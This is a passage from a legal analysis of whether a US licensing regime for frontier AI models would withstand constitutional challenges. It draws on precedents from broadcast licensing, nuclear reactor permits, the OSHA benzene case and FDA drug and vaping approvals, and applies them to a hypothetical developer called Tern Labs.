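The networks argued that Congress had empowered the FCC only to prevent interference, and that if "public interest" also covered business contracts, it was too vague to be constitutional. The Court ruled against them five to two. Frankfurter found the limits of the FCC's power in the rest of the act, which told the FCC to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio" and to distribute service fairly among communities. The public interest therefore meant the interest of listeners, and a contract that kept the World Series off the air plainly affected them.

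Frankfurter also defended the loose wording because radio was new and changing fast, and a detailed list of powers would have limited the FCC to the problems Congress already knew about. Defenders of an AI law could make the same argument with at least as much force.

Justice Murphy argued in dissent that the standard did not reach network contracts, not that it was too indefinite. "The subject is one of such scope and importance as to warrant explicit mention," he wrote. That reasoning is close to what the Court now calls the major questions doctrine, and it would have a better chance today. If an AI agency with a "public interest" standard announced that it would refuse models from any developer with an exclusive cloud-computing contract, *NBC* would help the agency answer a nondelegation challenge, but a court might well hold that Congress had to authorize such a policy clearly.

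### Did the ruling depend on scarcity?

Frankfurter returned repeatedly to the shortage of frequencies. If two nearby stations use the same frequency, neither can be heard properly, so somebody has to choose between them. AI models do not exclude one another in this way. If Tern Labs releases a model, its rivals can still release theirs. Advanced chips may be scarce, but developers can buy or rent them from private companies without the government deciding who gets them.

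The free-speech part of *NBC* depended on scarcity. Frankfurter wrote that radio, unlike other means of expression, is not available to everyone, and that this is why the government may regulate it. A developer who argued that releasing a model was a form of speech could therefore distinguish *NBC* quite easily.

The delegation holding is separate. It takes up one paragraph of a 35-page opinion and rests on the railroad case, which did not involve scarce frequencies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Justice Kagan cited *NBC* alongside rulings on air quality, shareholder voting and gas prices, and explained that in such cases the surrounding statute had supplied the necessary content. She did not mention scarcity there. Under current law, then, a challenger could not defeat an AI approval statute just by pointing out that AI does not depend on scarce frequencies.

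Scarcity still mattered indirectly, because it helped give "public interest" its meaning in radio. A regulator with two applicants for one frequency knows to avoid interference and waste, and to ask which station would serve listeners better. Without a shortage, the phrase's meaning has to come from somewhere else. The railroad commission could draw on decades of experience with rates and service. A judge who shares Justice Gorsuch's view of the phrase could say that an AI agency would have neither a shortage to manage nor an established practice to follow. The lack of practice is a weaker objection than it looks, because radio regulators had little useful practice to follow in 1927 either.

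Besides naming the harms to prevent, Congress could make the meaning of "public interest" clearer by specifying what an application must contain. Radio applicants had to give information about their citizenship, character, finances and technical ability, and Murphy took this requirement as evidence of what the FCC should consider. If an AI law required developers to submit the results of weapons tests and their plans for preventing theft of the model, a court could more easily conclude that "public interest" meant protection from those dangers.

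### A hearing that comes too late

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station on 1230 kilocycles in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Two months later Ashbacker Radio asked to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would interfere intolerably with each other. In June it granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and scheduled a hearing on Ashbacker's the same day.

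The FCC argued that it had not refused Ashbacker's application, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945). Congress had given applicants the right to a hearing before the FCC refused them, and the Court held that this right became "an empty thing" once a competitor, Fetzer, had the only frequency. Ashbacker would have had to show that the FCC should take back Fetzer's license, which is much harder than winning a frequency that is still free. Justice Frankfurter dissented. He assumed that the FCC had compared the applications before choosing, and objected to imposing courtroom procedure on an agency when Congress had not asked for it.

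The decision rests on the Communications Act rather than the Due Process Clause, so Congress could give AI developers less protection. It also has little direct application to AI models, because approving one does not prevent approval of another. It would matter if Congress limited the number of approvals, for instance by allowing only three developers to release models above a certain size. Even in broadcasting, the FCC now settles most competing applications for new licenses by auction, though the winner must still meet the public-interest standard.

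The Court's concern about timing applies more widely. If the agency publicly declared Tern's whole type of model unsafe, and then offered a hearing at which Tern had to prove it wrong, Tern could argue that the agency had made its decision before the hearing. The agency would reply that the FCC also announced in advance whom it would refuse, and that the Court upheld those rules. But Frankfurter stressed in *NBC* that the FCC still had to judge each application. A hearing before officials who were willing to change their minds would be consistent with both cases.

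### Favoritism and the courts

The usual complaint about a "public interest" standard is that officials can use it to help their friends and punish their critics. Congress heard a version of this complaint in the 1920s. Senator Clarence Dill, who managed the radio bill, conceded that monopolies could gain control of radio if the new commission became servile to them. He answered that somebody had to hold the power and that he would not assume the worst in advance.

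Recent critics can point to an April 2026 order in which the FCC required eight ABC-owned stations to apply early for license renewal. Lindsay (2026), in *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*, reports that the order invoked the public-interest standard. Disney and ABC (2026) complained in their lawsuit that the licenses had between two and a half and just over five years left, and that ABC now had to consider the danger to its licenses whenever a decision might anger the administration. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, instead attributed the order to an investigation into whether the companies had discriminated on grounds such as race and gender.

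On November 25 a federal judge blocked the early reviews, finding that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech. "This is not a close case," she wrote (Commander 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She refused to issue the broader order ABC wanted against threats and sanctions, according to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*.

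The courts did their job, as defenders of loose standards can fairly say, but the judge relied on the First Amendment, not on any limit in the words "public interest". A developer whose model lost out because a rival had better connections might have no First Amendment claim. Relief also took seven months. ABC could keep broadcasting in the meantime because federal law keeps a license in force while a renewal is pending, but a developer waiting for its first approval would have had nothing to sell.

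Ordinary judicial review offers some protection even when speech is not involved. The FCC has to make findings and give reasons, and a court can overturn a decision that lacks evidence or that the statute does not allow. This works well against an official who has no respectable reason for a decision, but less well when the standard allows many, because the official can choose the one that produces the result he wants. *NBC* gives judges little room to look further, since Frankfurter wrote that they should not decide whether a policy actually serves the public interest.

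Clearer rules would make favoritism easier to detect. The Desk (2026), a broadcasting news site, reports that neither Congress nor the FCC has ever defined the standard. The network rules did define part of it, but the phrase as a whole remains undefined. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, urged the FCC to put its ideas about the public interest into proposed rules that broadcasters could challenge in court, instead of pursuing them through an open-ended renewal process. Congress could require an AI agency to write such rules before deciding its first application. Tern would then know the criteria in advance and could show a court where the agency had departed from them.

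Such rules would not make a statute constitutional if it lacked an intelligible principle. In *Whitman*, the air-quality case, Justice Scalia rejected the idea that an agency can cure an unlawful delegation by choosing a narrower reading of its own power.

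## Nuclear reactors and workplace chemicals: how safe must be safe enough

A court can save a statute by reading an agency's power narrowly, but the agency cannot do so itself. Courts have a reason to read a safety law this way when it tells an agency to keep people safe without specifying how much risk may remain. Two such laws are relevant to AI in different ways. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set up an approval regime for nuclear reactors, where an accident would be rare but could harm a great many people. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the government set workplace safety standards, including limits on chemicals whose effects may take decades to appear, but it is not an approval regime.

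### Reactors and "adequate protection"

Before licensing a reactor to operate, the government must find that operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define "adequate". The Atomic Energy Commission decided whether protection was adequate until Congress replaced it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) under a 1974 law.

The 1954 act required a company to get permission twice, first to build a reactor and then to run it. Once the reactor was finished, the company had to update its application, and the commission had to find that the plant matched the application and would operate lawfully. The commission then had to issue the operating license unless someone showed a good reason to refuse. Congress was much less clear about what the commission had to find before allowing construction.

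The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961) concerned a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a provisional construction permit in 1956, although its expert advisers were noncommittal at best about the reactor's safety. Three unions objected, and after long hearings the commission found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run there without undue risk. It postponed a definitive finding until the company asked to operate the plant. It conceded that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release.

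The unions argued that the commission had to be equally certain at both stages, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brennan thought a tentative first finding made sense for a fast-changing technology, because engineers might solve some of the problems during construction. The congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy had also known about the practice for years without asking the commission to change it.

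The unions also feared that the commission would find it hard to refuse a license after the company had spent heavily on construction. Brennan replied that the law barred the commission from considering the investment, and that the company was building at its own risk. Even with a license, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one. Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, still expected the investment to put pressure on the commission, writing, "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

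### Which dangers count, and whether cost does

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, wanted the commission to consider a possible attack from Cuba, but it refused to hear evidence about one. It said that nobody could design a civilian reactor to withstand every modern weapon, that defense was the military's job, and that much of the relevant information was secret.

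The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Judge McGowan, writing for the court, called the act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave an agency without closely prescribing how to carry it out. He thought Congress had in mind industrial accidents, stolen nuclear material and leaked secrets. An applicant therefore had to guard against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might do decades later. Siegel's due-process claim also failed, because the commission did not have to hear evidence on a question it could lawfully ignore.

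An AI agency would often face this problem, since many of the harms people fear would come from someone misusing a model. If Congress required only "adequate protection", the agency might treat misuse by a hostile government as the military's responsibility, or it might refuse to approve Tern Labs' model because of that risk. *Siegel* suggests that a court could accept either choice. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, so the agency's view would now carry less weight. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating whose misuse the agency must consider.

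The question of cost reached the D.C. Circuit in the 1980s. Engineers keep finding ways to make reactors safer, and the NRC sometimes orders the owners of existing plants to adopt them. Under a 1985 rule, the agency would generally order a change only if the gain in safety justified the expense. The rule made an exception for changes needed for adequate protection. But the NRC told the court that it would still weigh cost when deciding whether to raise the standard for adequate protection.

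Judge Mikva rejected this in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). He divided the NRC's power into two tiers. Under the first, it had to ensure adequate protection and could not consider cost in setting that level or in applying it to a particular plant. Under the second, it could order safety measures beyond that level and was free to weigh their cost. He added that adequate protection did not mean zero risk. Judge Williams, concurring, declined to join the discussion of the first tier because he thought the parties agreed about it.

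The NRC issued a clearer rule in 1988. The NRC says that, under this rule, cost plays no role in defining or ensuring adequate protection. The court upheld the rule the next year, according to *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) in the legal digest ELR.

None of these rulings decided a nondelegation claim. The challengers argued that the regulator had misread or exceeded the Atomic Energy Act, and the courts interpreted the act in response. Even McGowan's remark about the act's unusual breadth came in a case about whether the commission had stayed within its power, not whether Congress could grant it. A nondelegation challenge to "adequate protection" would probably fail, because in *Whitman* the Supreme Court accepted "requisite to protect the public health," a standard that also excludes cost. But anyone defending an AI law that borrowed the phrase would be relying on that comparison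 rather than on a holding about reactors.

### Separate permits for training and release

Congress could copy the two-stage license by requiring one permit to train a frontier model and another to release it. Before training, Tern cannot know exactly what its model will be able to do, much as the reactor company could not supply every technical detail in 1956. The agency could make a tentative finding before training, based on Tern's security and testing plans, and a definitive one when it had a model to test.

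Reactors and AI models become dangerous at different stages. A reactor without fuel cannot release radioactive material, but a trained model can do harm before its developer releases it, because someone could steal the weights or an employee could misuse the model inside the company. *Power Reactor* supports postponing a final judgment about the dangers of release, but it gives much less support to an agency that approves training and leaves the danger of theft for later.

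Douglas's worry about momentum also applies here. Suppose Tern spends $2 billion on training under a provisional permit, and the finished model does badly in the agency's tests. Congress can forbid the agency to consider the $2 billion. The permit can also state that release may never be approved, which would make it hard for Tern to claim a protected interest in a release license. But the officials would still know about the money. Congress could reduce the pressure on them by requiring a review partway through training, when a refusal would waste less money.

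Congress should also write the first finding into the statute. The 1954 act did not specify how certain the commission had to be about safety before allowing construction, so the commission largely set that standard itself, by regulation. The Supreme Court accepted a general duty to protect health and safety as sufficient, but a judge who favored Justice Gorsuch's stricter test might not.

For AI, the most useful part of the scheme may be the gradual increase in a reactor's power. An agency could let Tern offer its model to a few hundred vetted testers, then to paying customers, and require a new finding before each step. Publication of the weights would have to come last.

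### The benzene limit

Benzene is a chemical found in gasoline and many solvents. By the 1970s researchers had linked heavy exposure to leukemia, including among Turkish shoemakers who worked in air containing 150 to 650 parts per million of benzene. The legal limit in American workplaces was 10 parts per million. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 1 part per million, although it had no direct evidence that exposure at 10 caused leukemia.

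OSHA followed its general policy for substances that cause cancer. It presumed no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could meet without ruin. The agency thought Congress required this by telling it to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no worker would suffer material harm to health. Another section of the statute defined a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The government argued that this definition added almost nothing.

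The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. No opinion won a majority. Justice Stevens wrote for himself and two others, and Justice Powell joined most of his opinion. Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe just because it carries some risk. Before tightening the limit, OSHA therefore had to find that exposure at the old level posed a significant risk and that a change would reduce it.

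One of Stevens's reasons for this reading was that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to let OSHA impose enormous costs over any of the thousands of suspected carcinogens in American workplaces. He also wrote that without a requirement of significant risk, the act might be the kind of sweeping delegation that the Court had struck down in 1935 as unconstitutional, and that judges should prefer a reading that avoids this. He did not decide whether the broader reading would be unconstitutional. Powell joined this part of the opinion but noted separately that he took no view on that question.

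Stevens illustrated "significant" with two numbers. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing gasoline vapor containing 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. Only three justices joined this passage. The two odds are also a million times apart, so they leave many real disputes unresolved.

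The benzene dispute may have been one of them. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. OSHA would have had a much stronger case if it had shown that the true figure was probably close to this ceiling and explained why it considered such a risk significant. Instead it dismissed the estimate, partly because it considered no level of exposure safe.

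The requirement that a risk be "significant" does not specify how much risk is too much. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, wrote that whether a risk is tolerable is partly a question of policy, and Stevens agreed. Chief Justice Burger, who joined Stevens's opinion, admitted that it was difficult to say precisely what the requirement meant. But the requirement did stop OSHA from acting on a bare possibility of harm, and it gave judges a finding to review.

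### Justice Rehnquist's objection

Justice Rehnquist provided the fifth vote against the benzene limit, but he wanted to strike down the statutory provision it was based on. He thought Congress had to decide whether to disregard possible future deaths because preventing them costs too much, and that it had avoided doing so. He considered that question one of the hardest anyone could face.

Rehnquist found the evidence in the act's history. An early version of the bill would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Dominick objected that this was impossible, and asked what the government would do about mosquitoes biting workers in Florida. Congress eventually settled on "material" impairment and "to the extent feasible". Rehnquist thought the second phrase required OSHA to be as protective as it could and excused it when it could not. Where no safe level was known, the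 provision gave OSHA no standard for choosing a limit between absolute safety and the ruin of an industry.

According to *Whitman*, even Rehnquist would have upheld the provision if it had not allowed OSHA to consider cost. On that view, Mikva's reading strengthens the reactor standard, because it means Congress has already ruled out trading safety for money. Under a standard like the FRONTIER Act's, an official weighs benefit against risk and so has more of the choice that troubled Rehnquist.

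### A challenge to the whole workplace law

In 2021 Allstates Refractory Contractors, an industrial contractor that had been fined $10,000 over a catwalk injury, challenged OSHA's power to issue permanent safety standards of any kind. It argued that the words "reasonably necessary or appropriate" gave OSHA no intelligible principle. In *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Julie A. Su* (2023), two of the three Sixth Circuit judges rejected this argument.

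Judge Griffin relied on the significant-risk requirement and on a 1981 case about cotton dust, in which the Supreme Court said a standard must also be feasible. He stressed that both limits came from the words of the act, not from any promise by OSHA to restrain itself.

Griffin also interpreted Congress's statement that OSHA "may" issue standards to mean that OSHA must issue them whenever a hazard requires it. This reading is strained, but it helped him distinguish the hot oil case of 1935, in which the President could choose whether to act. The drafters of an AI law could make such a reading unnecessary by writing "shall".

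Judge Nalbandian dissented because he thought Congress had let OSHA act without first finding any particular facts and had not given it enough guidance about what to do when it acted. The significant-risk requirement looks like a good answer to the first objection, as long as it is binding. Griffin agreed with other appeals courts that the cotton dust case had made it binding.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024. Justice Thomas (2024), in *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Julie A. Su*, objected that the act may be the broadest delegation to an agency in federal law. He noted that OSHA had claimed authority over everything from the design of lawnmowers to contact between trainers and whales at SeaWorld. He compared the act to a law letting the tax authorities impose any tax they deemed "appropriate". The comparison is unfair to Congress, because the act requires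 OSHA's standards to serve workplace safety, while his hypothetical tax has no stated purpose.

Justice Gorsuch also wanted to take the case but did not write an opinion. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. Still, of the five justices who had shown interest in reconsidering the intelligible principle test, only two publicly supported using this case to do it.

### Narrowing a law instead of striking it down

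In the Benzene case, as in the railroad case of 1932 and the phone case of 2025, the justices gave a loose phrase a narrower meaning and left the statute in place. If Tern brought a nondelegation challenge to a vague AI safety law, the court would be more likely to narrow the law than to strike it down.

That could be enough for Tern. If the agency refused to approve Tern's model because nobody could prove it harmless, Tern could ask a court to read "safe" as "free of significant risk" and make the agency decide again. A ruling for Tern would leave the approval regime in place.

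A court can do this only if Congress has given it something to interpret. Stevens had the word "safe", but the majority in the hot oil case could find no standard at all. A judge also could not easily soften a clear command. Stevens accepted that OSHA's reading would have been proper if Congress had wanted to eliminate every risk of serious harm. An AI law that demanded zero risk would leave the agency very little to decide, though it might be terrible policy.

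### Finding a significant risk without an accident record

The worst harms people expect from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, have no accident record. A significant-risk requirement would not necessarily stop an agency from acting against them. In the Benzene case, Stevens wrote that OSHA did not have to wait for deaths or reach anything like scientific certainty, and that it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He gave the example of vinyl chloride, for which OSHA had animal studies, including one in which 100 of 200 animals died during 11 months of exposure. Powell would have gone further and allowed OSHA to rely on expert testimony if no known method could produce a reasonable estimate.

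For AI, the closest equivalent to an animal study may be a trial in which volunteers attempt dangerous laboratory tasks with access to the model. If the model helps them a great deal, the agency has evidence of danger before any attack. Congress should tell the agency to use the "best available evidence", because Stevens based part of OSHA's freedom on that phrase in the workplace act.

The agency would still have a harder job than OSHA. Scientists knew that heavy exposure to benzene caused leukemia and were arguing about smaller doses. A laboratory trial can show that a model makes one step of an attack easier, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what else stands in their way. Experts can estimate these things, and a court would probably accept a careful explanation. Unless Congress had authorized it, the court would be less likely to accept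 a presumption that every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, because that would look too much like OSHA's cancer policy.

Stevens's numbers could also mislead an AI agency, because they measure the risk to one person. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 Americans. Spread over about 340 million people, that adds roughly one chance in 3.4 billion to each person's yearly risk of death. This looks insignificant compared with the glass of chlorinated water, but few people would dismiss the risk of the attack itself. The agency could reply that whether a risk is "significant" is largely a policy judgment and that it may consider the size of the disaster. Congress could settle the matter by defining the risk as the chance of the attack, not the chance that a particular person will die in it.

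Stevens suggested one way to manage uncertainty. If OSHA set a limit of 5 parts per million, it could still require medical tests for workers exposed to less, and lower the limit if the tests showed harm. An AI agency could similarly approve a model on condition that the developer monitor its use and report signs of misuse. This would work for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, but much less well for one whose weights anyone can download.

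When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, because the side proposing a rule normally carries that burden. But Stevens noted that Congress can put it on manufacturers, as it had for pesticides. Reactor licensing also favors caution, since the regulator must find that a plant is safe before it can run. If an AI law required a finding of safety, Tern would lose whenever the evidence was evenly balanced, but it would win the same case if the agency could refuse a model only after finding a significant risk.

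## New drugs and vaping products: the closest models for approval before sale

Congress put the burden of proof on manufacturers of new drugs, as it did for pesticides. A company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its drug is safe and works, and the FDA must refuse approval if it has too little information to judge safety. The FDA applies a similar law to vaping products. These two laws are the closest existing models for AI approval because in both cases a private company develops a product, tests it and asks for permission to sell it to the public.

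### How the FDA approves a drug

*P.L. 75–717* (1938), as amended, forbids anyone to sell a new drug across state lines without FDA approval. Under the original version, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government objected or took more time, so the law worked more like a waiting period followed by a possible stop order. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Elsewhere, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962, Congress began requiring FDA approval and made companies prove that their drugs work.

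The law is less strict about testing drugs than about selling them. A company that wants to test a drug on people must tell the FDA and wait 30 days, but can then start unless the FDA objects. Congress could do the same for AI by letting developers test a model internally unless the agency stops them, and requiring approval only for release.

After the trials, the company sends the FDA its results and details of the drug's composition, manufacture and proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, a 180-day review period begins under federal regulations (eCFR). The company can agree to a longer review, and for most entirely new drugs the FDA aims for about ten months. Even if the FDA misses the deadline, the drug cannot go on sale without approval.

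When reviewers find problems, the FDA describes them in a "complete response letter". The company can do more work and resubmit the application, or it can insist on a formal decision. Under the FDA's *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), the agency must then offer the company an opportunity for a hearing on whether there are grounds for refusal. A company that loses has 60 days to seek review in a federal appeals court, which must accept the FDA's factual findings if the record adequately supports them.

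Congress listed the grounds. Leaving aside one about patent information, the FDA must refuse a drug if:

- the company's tests were not adequate to show whether the drug is safe;
- the tests show that it is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe;
- the company's manufacturing methods cannot ensure the drug's strength, quality and purity;
- the FDA has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe;
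- there is no "substantial evidence" that it works;
- its label is false or misleading.

If no ground for refusal applies, the FDA must approve the drug. Congress also defined "substantial evidence" as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect (quoted in *Smithkline Corp. v. Food and Drug Administration*, vLex).

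### Why the list of grounds matters

The grounds for refusal give the FDA a policy to pursue and limit its power, which is what the Supreme Court looks for in an intelligible principle. The FDA cannot refuse a drug because it costs too much or because the company's chief executive criticized the President. The grounds also determine what a hearing will be about, so a company can prepare for it. A company refused permission "in the public interest" might not know which experts to bring, but if the FDA finds no substantial evidence that a drug works, the company knows that it has to defend its trials and can bring a statistician.

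An AI law could copy this approach closely. Congress might require the agency to refuse a model if the developer's tests showed that it helps people make biological weapons, if the tests could not show whether it does, or if the developer's security was too weak to prevent theft of the weights. The agency would have to approve any other model.

An agency given a list must still use judgment. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about a supposed cancer remedy called Laetrile, the Supreme Court explained that a drug is unsafe if its possible benefits do not offset its potential to kill or injure. The FDA can therefore approve a poisonous chemotherapy drug and refuse a headache pill with the same side effects, but Congress has not specified how much benefit justifies how much harm. The current nondelegation test allows this, and Justice Gorsuch might also accept it in drug law, where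 decades of practice have given "safe" a fairly settled meaning.

Insufficient information is the ground for refusal most open to abuse, since a regulator can almost always ask for another study. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, warns that the FDA could impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. It still prefers such a process to informal White House pressure, because an established regulator has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring an AI agency to identify all missing evidence at the start of its review and justify any later request.

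### Refusal without a hearing

Lutrexin was a drug for premature labor and menstrual pain. The FDA let it go on sale in 1953 despite doubts about whether it worked, because companies then had to prove only safety. After Congress changed the law to require proof of effectiveness too, the FDA reviewed its older approvals, found no substantial evidence that Lutrexin worked and moved to withdraw it. The FDA refused the manufacturer a hearing because it thought none of the company's studies was adequate and well controlled.

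In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's power to deny a drug company a hearing when the company's own papers conclusively showed that it had no well-controlled studies. A company could not win without such studies, so a hearing would be pointless. Justice Douglas wrote that due process did not require one in that situation. Doctors' sincere belief in the drug could not replace the studies.

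The manufacturer still got its hearing, because a majority of the justices thought its studies were good enough to deserve one. Douglas explained in a footnote that the FDA has a stronger case for denying a hearing when the requirement is precise, such as that a study include a statistical analysis, which any reader can check. If the requirement calls for judgment, such as whether the researchers chose "suitable" patients, the FDA might have to hear the company's side.

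The FDA has taken the same approach to first-time applicants. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, Gasch describes how the agency's commissioner rejected an application for the drug Cothyrobal without a hearing, on the ground that the company had no adequate and well-controlled studies.

Suppose an AI law required results from a named test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents, and Tern Labs left them out. The agency could refuse the application without a hearing. If the law instead required "adequate" adversarial testing, and Tern submitted 400 pages on its testing, *Hynson* would support giving Tern a chance to defend its work. But Congress would not have to provide a courtroom-style hearing. The right to a hearing in *Hynson* came from the drug statute, and a written exchange might satisfy due process.

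### Is there a right to an unapproved product?

A company or its customers might argue more ambitiously that some liberties are too important to take away, however fair the hearing. Courts call this substantive due process. The D.C. Circuit considered a very sympathetic version of the argument in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

Abigail Burroughs died of cancer at 21 after failing to get experimental drugs. Her father founded a group that argued in court that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left had a fundamental right to buy drugs that had passed the first phase of human trials. That phase usually involves 20 to 80 people and shows only that a drug is safe enough for further testing. A three-judge panel sided with the group, two to one, but the full court reversed that decision, eight to two.

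Judge Griffith, writing for the majority, asked whether such a right was deeply rooted in the country's history. He found that American governments had regulated drugs for safety since colonial times. The group pointed out that Congress had required proof of effectiveness only since 1962, but these drugs had not been shown to be safe either. Because no fundamental right was at stake, the FDA needed only a rational reason for its rule, and protecting patients from unknown risks was one. Judge Rogers, dissenting, thought the majority had defined the right too narrowly and that the case was about a dying person's right to try to stay alive.

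A developer that wants to sell access to a chatbot has a far weaker claim than a dying patient. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call due-process concerns about AI approval negligible. That is right for claims like the developer's, but too strong for disputes about procedure. They sensibly advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

### Applicants and license holders

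A company applying for its first drug approval can reasonably argue that it has a protected interest. The FDA "shall" approve a drug if no ground for refusal applies, and under *Roth* (the case of the teacher on a one-year contract) a rule of that kind can create an entitlement. The FDA could answer that the word "safe" leaves it so much discretion that nobody can know in advance whether a drug qualifies. Courts have had little reason to settle this, because the drug statute already provides for a hearing. If an AI law had no hearing provision, a court might assume that the developer had a protected interest and ask whether the procedure was adequate under *Mathews*.

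A company with an approved drug is in a much stronger position because its approval has no expiry date, and Congress lets the government withdraw it only on specified findings, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. OpenJurist's *Pfizer Inc v. L Richardson* describes an exception for immediate dangers to public health, which allows the government to suspend approval first and hold an expedited hearing afterwards.

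In October 2020 the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit. The FDA held a hearing two years later, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. A first-time applicant with the same trial results could not have sold the drug during those two and a half years.

Congress also favored existing products when it raised the standard for drugs in 1962. It treated drugs already on the market as approved and gave their makers two years to develop evidence that they worked, according to FindLaw's summary of *Hynson*.

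Congress would need to decide how long an AI developer's approval lasts and whether it covers later versions of the model. If the approval lasts until the agency withdraws it, the developer almost certainly has a protected interest in it. If it expires after 12 months, the developer has little claim to a renewal unless the law promises one. If it doesn't cover later versions, a developer that retrains its model every few weeks could become a first-time applicant again each time.

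### Vaping products and the public health

In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the FDA had no power over ordinary tobacco products, and in 2009 Congress gave it that power in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. A company now needs the FDA's permission to sell any tobacco product that was not on the market on February 15, 2007. This includes modified versions of older products, although products substantially equivalent to older ones have a shorter route to permission.

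The FDA must refuse an application to sell a new vaping product unless the company shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Nobody can show that a nicotine product is harmless, so Congress told the FDA to consider the effect on the population as a whole, including the chance that the product will help existing tobacco users quit and the chance that it will attract people who do not use tobacco.

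Suppose a mango-flavored vape would lead 30,000 smokers to quit and 10,000 teenagers to start. Congress told the FDA to consider both effects but did not say whether the first outweighs the second. The standard would probably still pass the current nondelegation test, since it is at least as specific as the air-quality standard in *Whitman*. A stricter judge could object, as Justice Rehnquist did in the Benzene case, that Congress left the hardest choice to the agency.

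Tobacco product applicants get fewer procedural protections than drug companies do. The FDA does not have to offer a hearing before it refuses a tobacco product, though it must explain how to fix the application where practicable. The company then has 30 days to challenge the refusal in court. Before withdrawing an existing authorization, however, the FDA must give notice and an opportunity for an informal hearing.

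The FDA must also decide within 180 days, a deadline it has often missed. In a September 2026 lawsuit, the tobacco company Altria (2026) alleged that the FDA had a backlog of millions of applications and that even products in a pilot program had waited far longer than 180 days. A court can order a late agency to decide, but it will not normally order the agency to approve the application.

### The power to add products

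The 2009 act automatically covered cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco. It also let the FDA add any other tobacco product by regulation. In 2016 the FDA added vaping products, so companies could no longer lawfully sell most of them without authorization, although the FDA delayed enforcement for several years.

Big Time Vapes, a small manufacturer and retailer, sued with a trade association. They argued that Congress had given no guidance about which products to add to the act's coverage, much as it had given the President none about hot oil. Smith (2020) rejected this argument for the Fifth Circuit in *Big Time Vapes, Incorporated v. Food & Drug Administration*. He found a policy in the act's stated purposes, which included protecting public health and reducing tobacco use by young people. He found limits in the definition of a tobacco product, which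 had to be "made or derived from tobacco", and in the detailed rules that Congress itself had written for every product the act covered. Smith thought the delegation closely resembled the one in the sex-offender law in *Gundy*.

This decision is narrow because the companies challenged only the power to choose which products the act covers. They did not claim that "appropriate for the protection of the public health" gives the FDA too little guidance when it approves or refuses a product, and Smith did not decide that question. Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2021), in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, described the issue the same way when they urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court declined to hear it.

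Other companies did challenge the approval standard itself in 2026, but they argued that it was vague. Wilson (2026), in *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, answered that Congress prohibited selling without approval, which a company can easily understand, and that the standard itself does not prohibit any conduct. An AI approval standard would presumably be protected from a vagueness challenge in the Fifth Circuit for the same reason.

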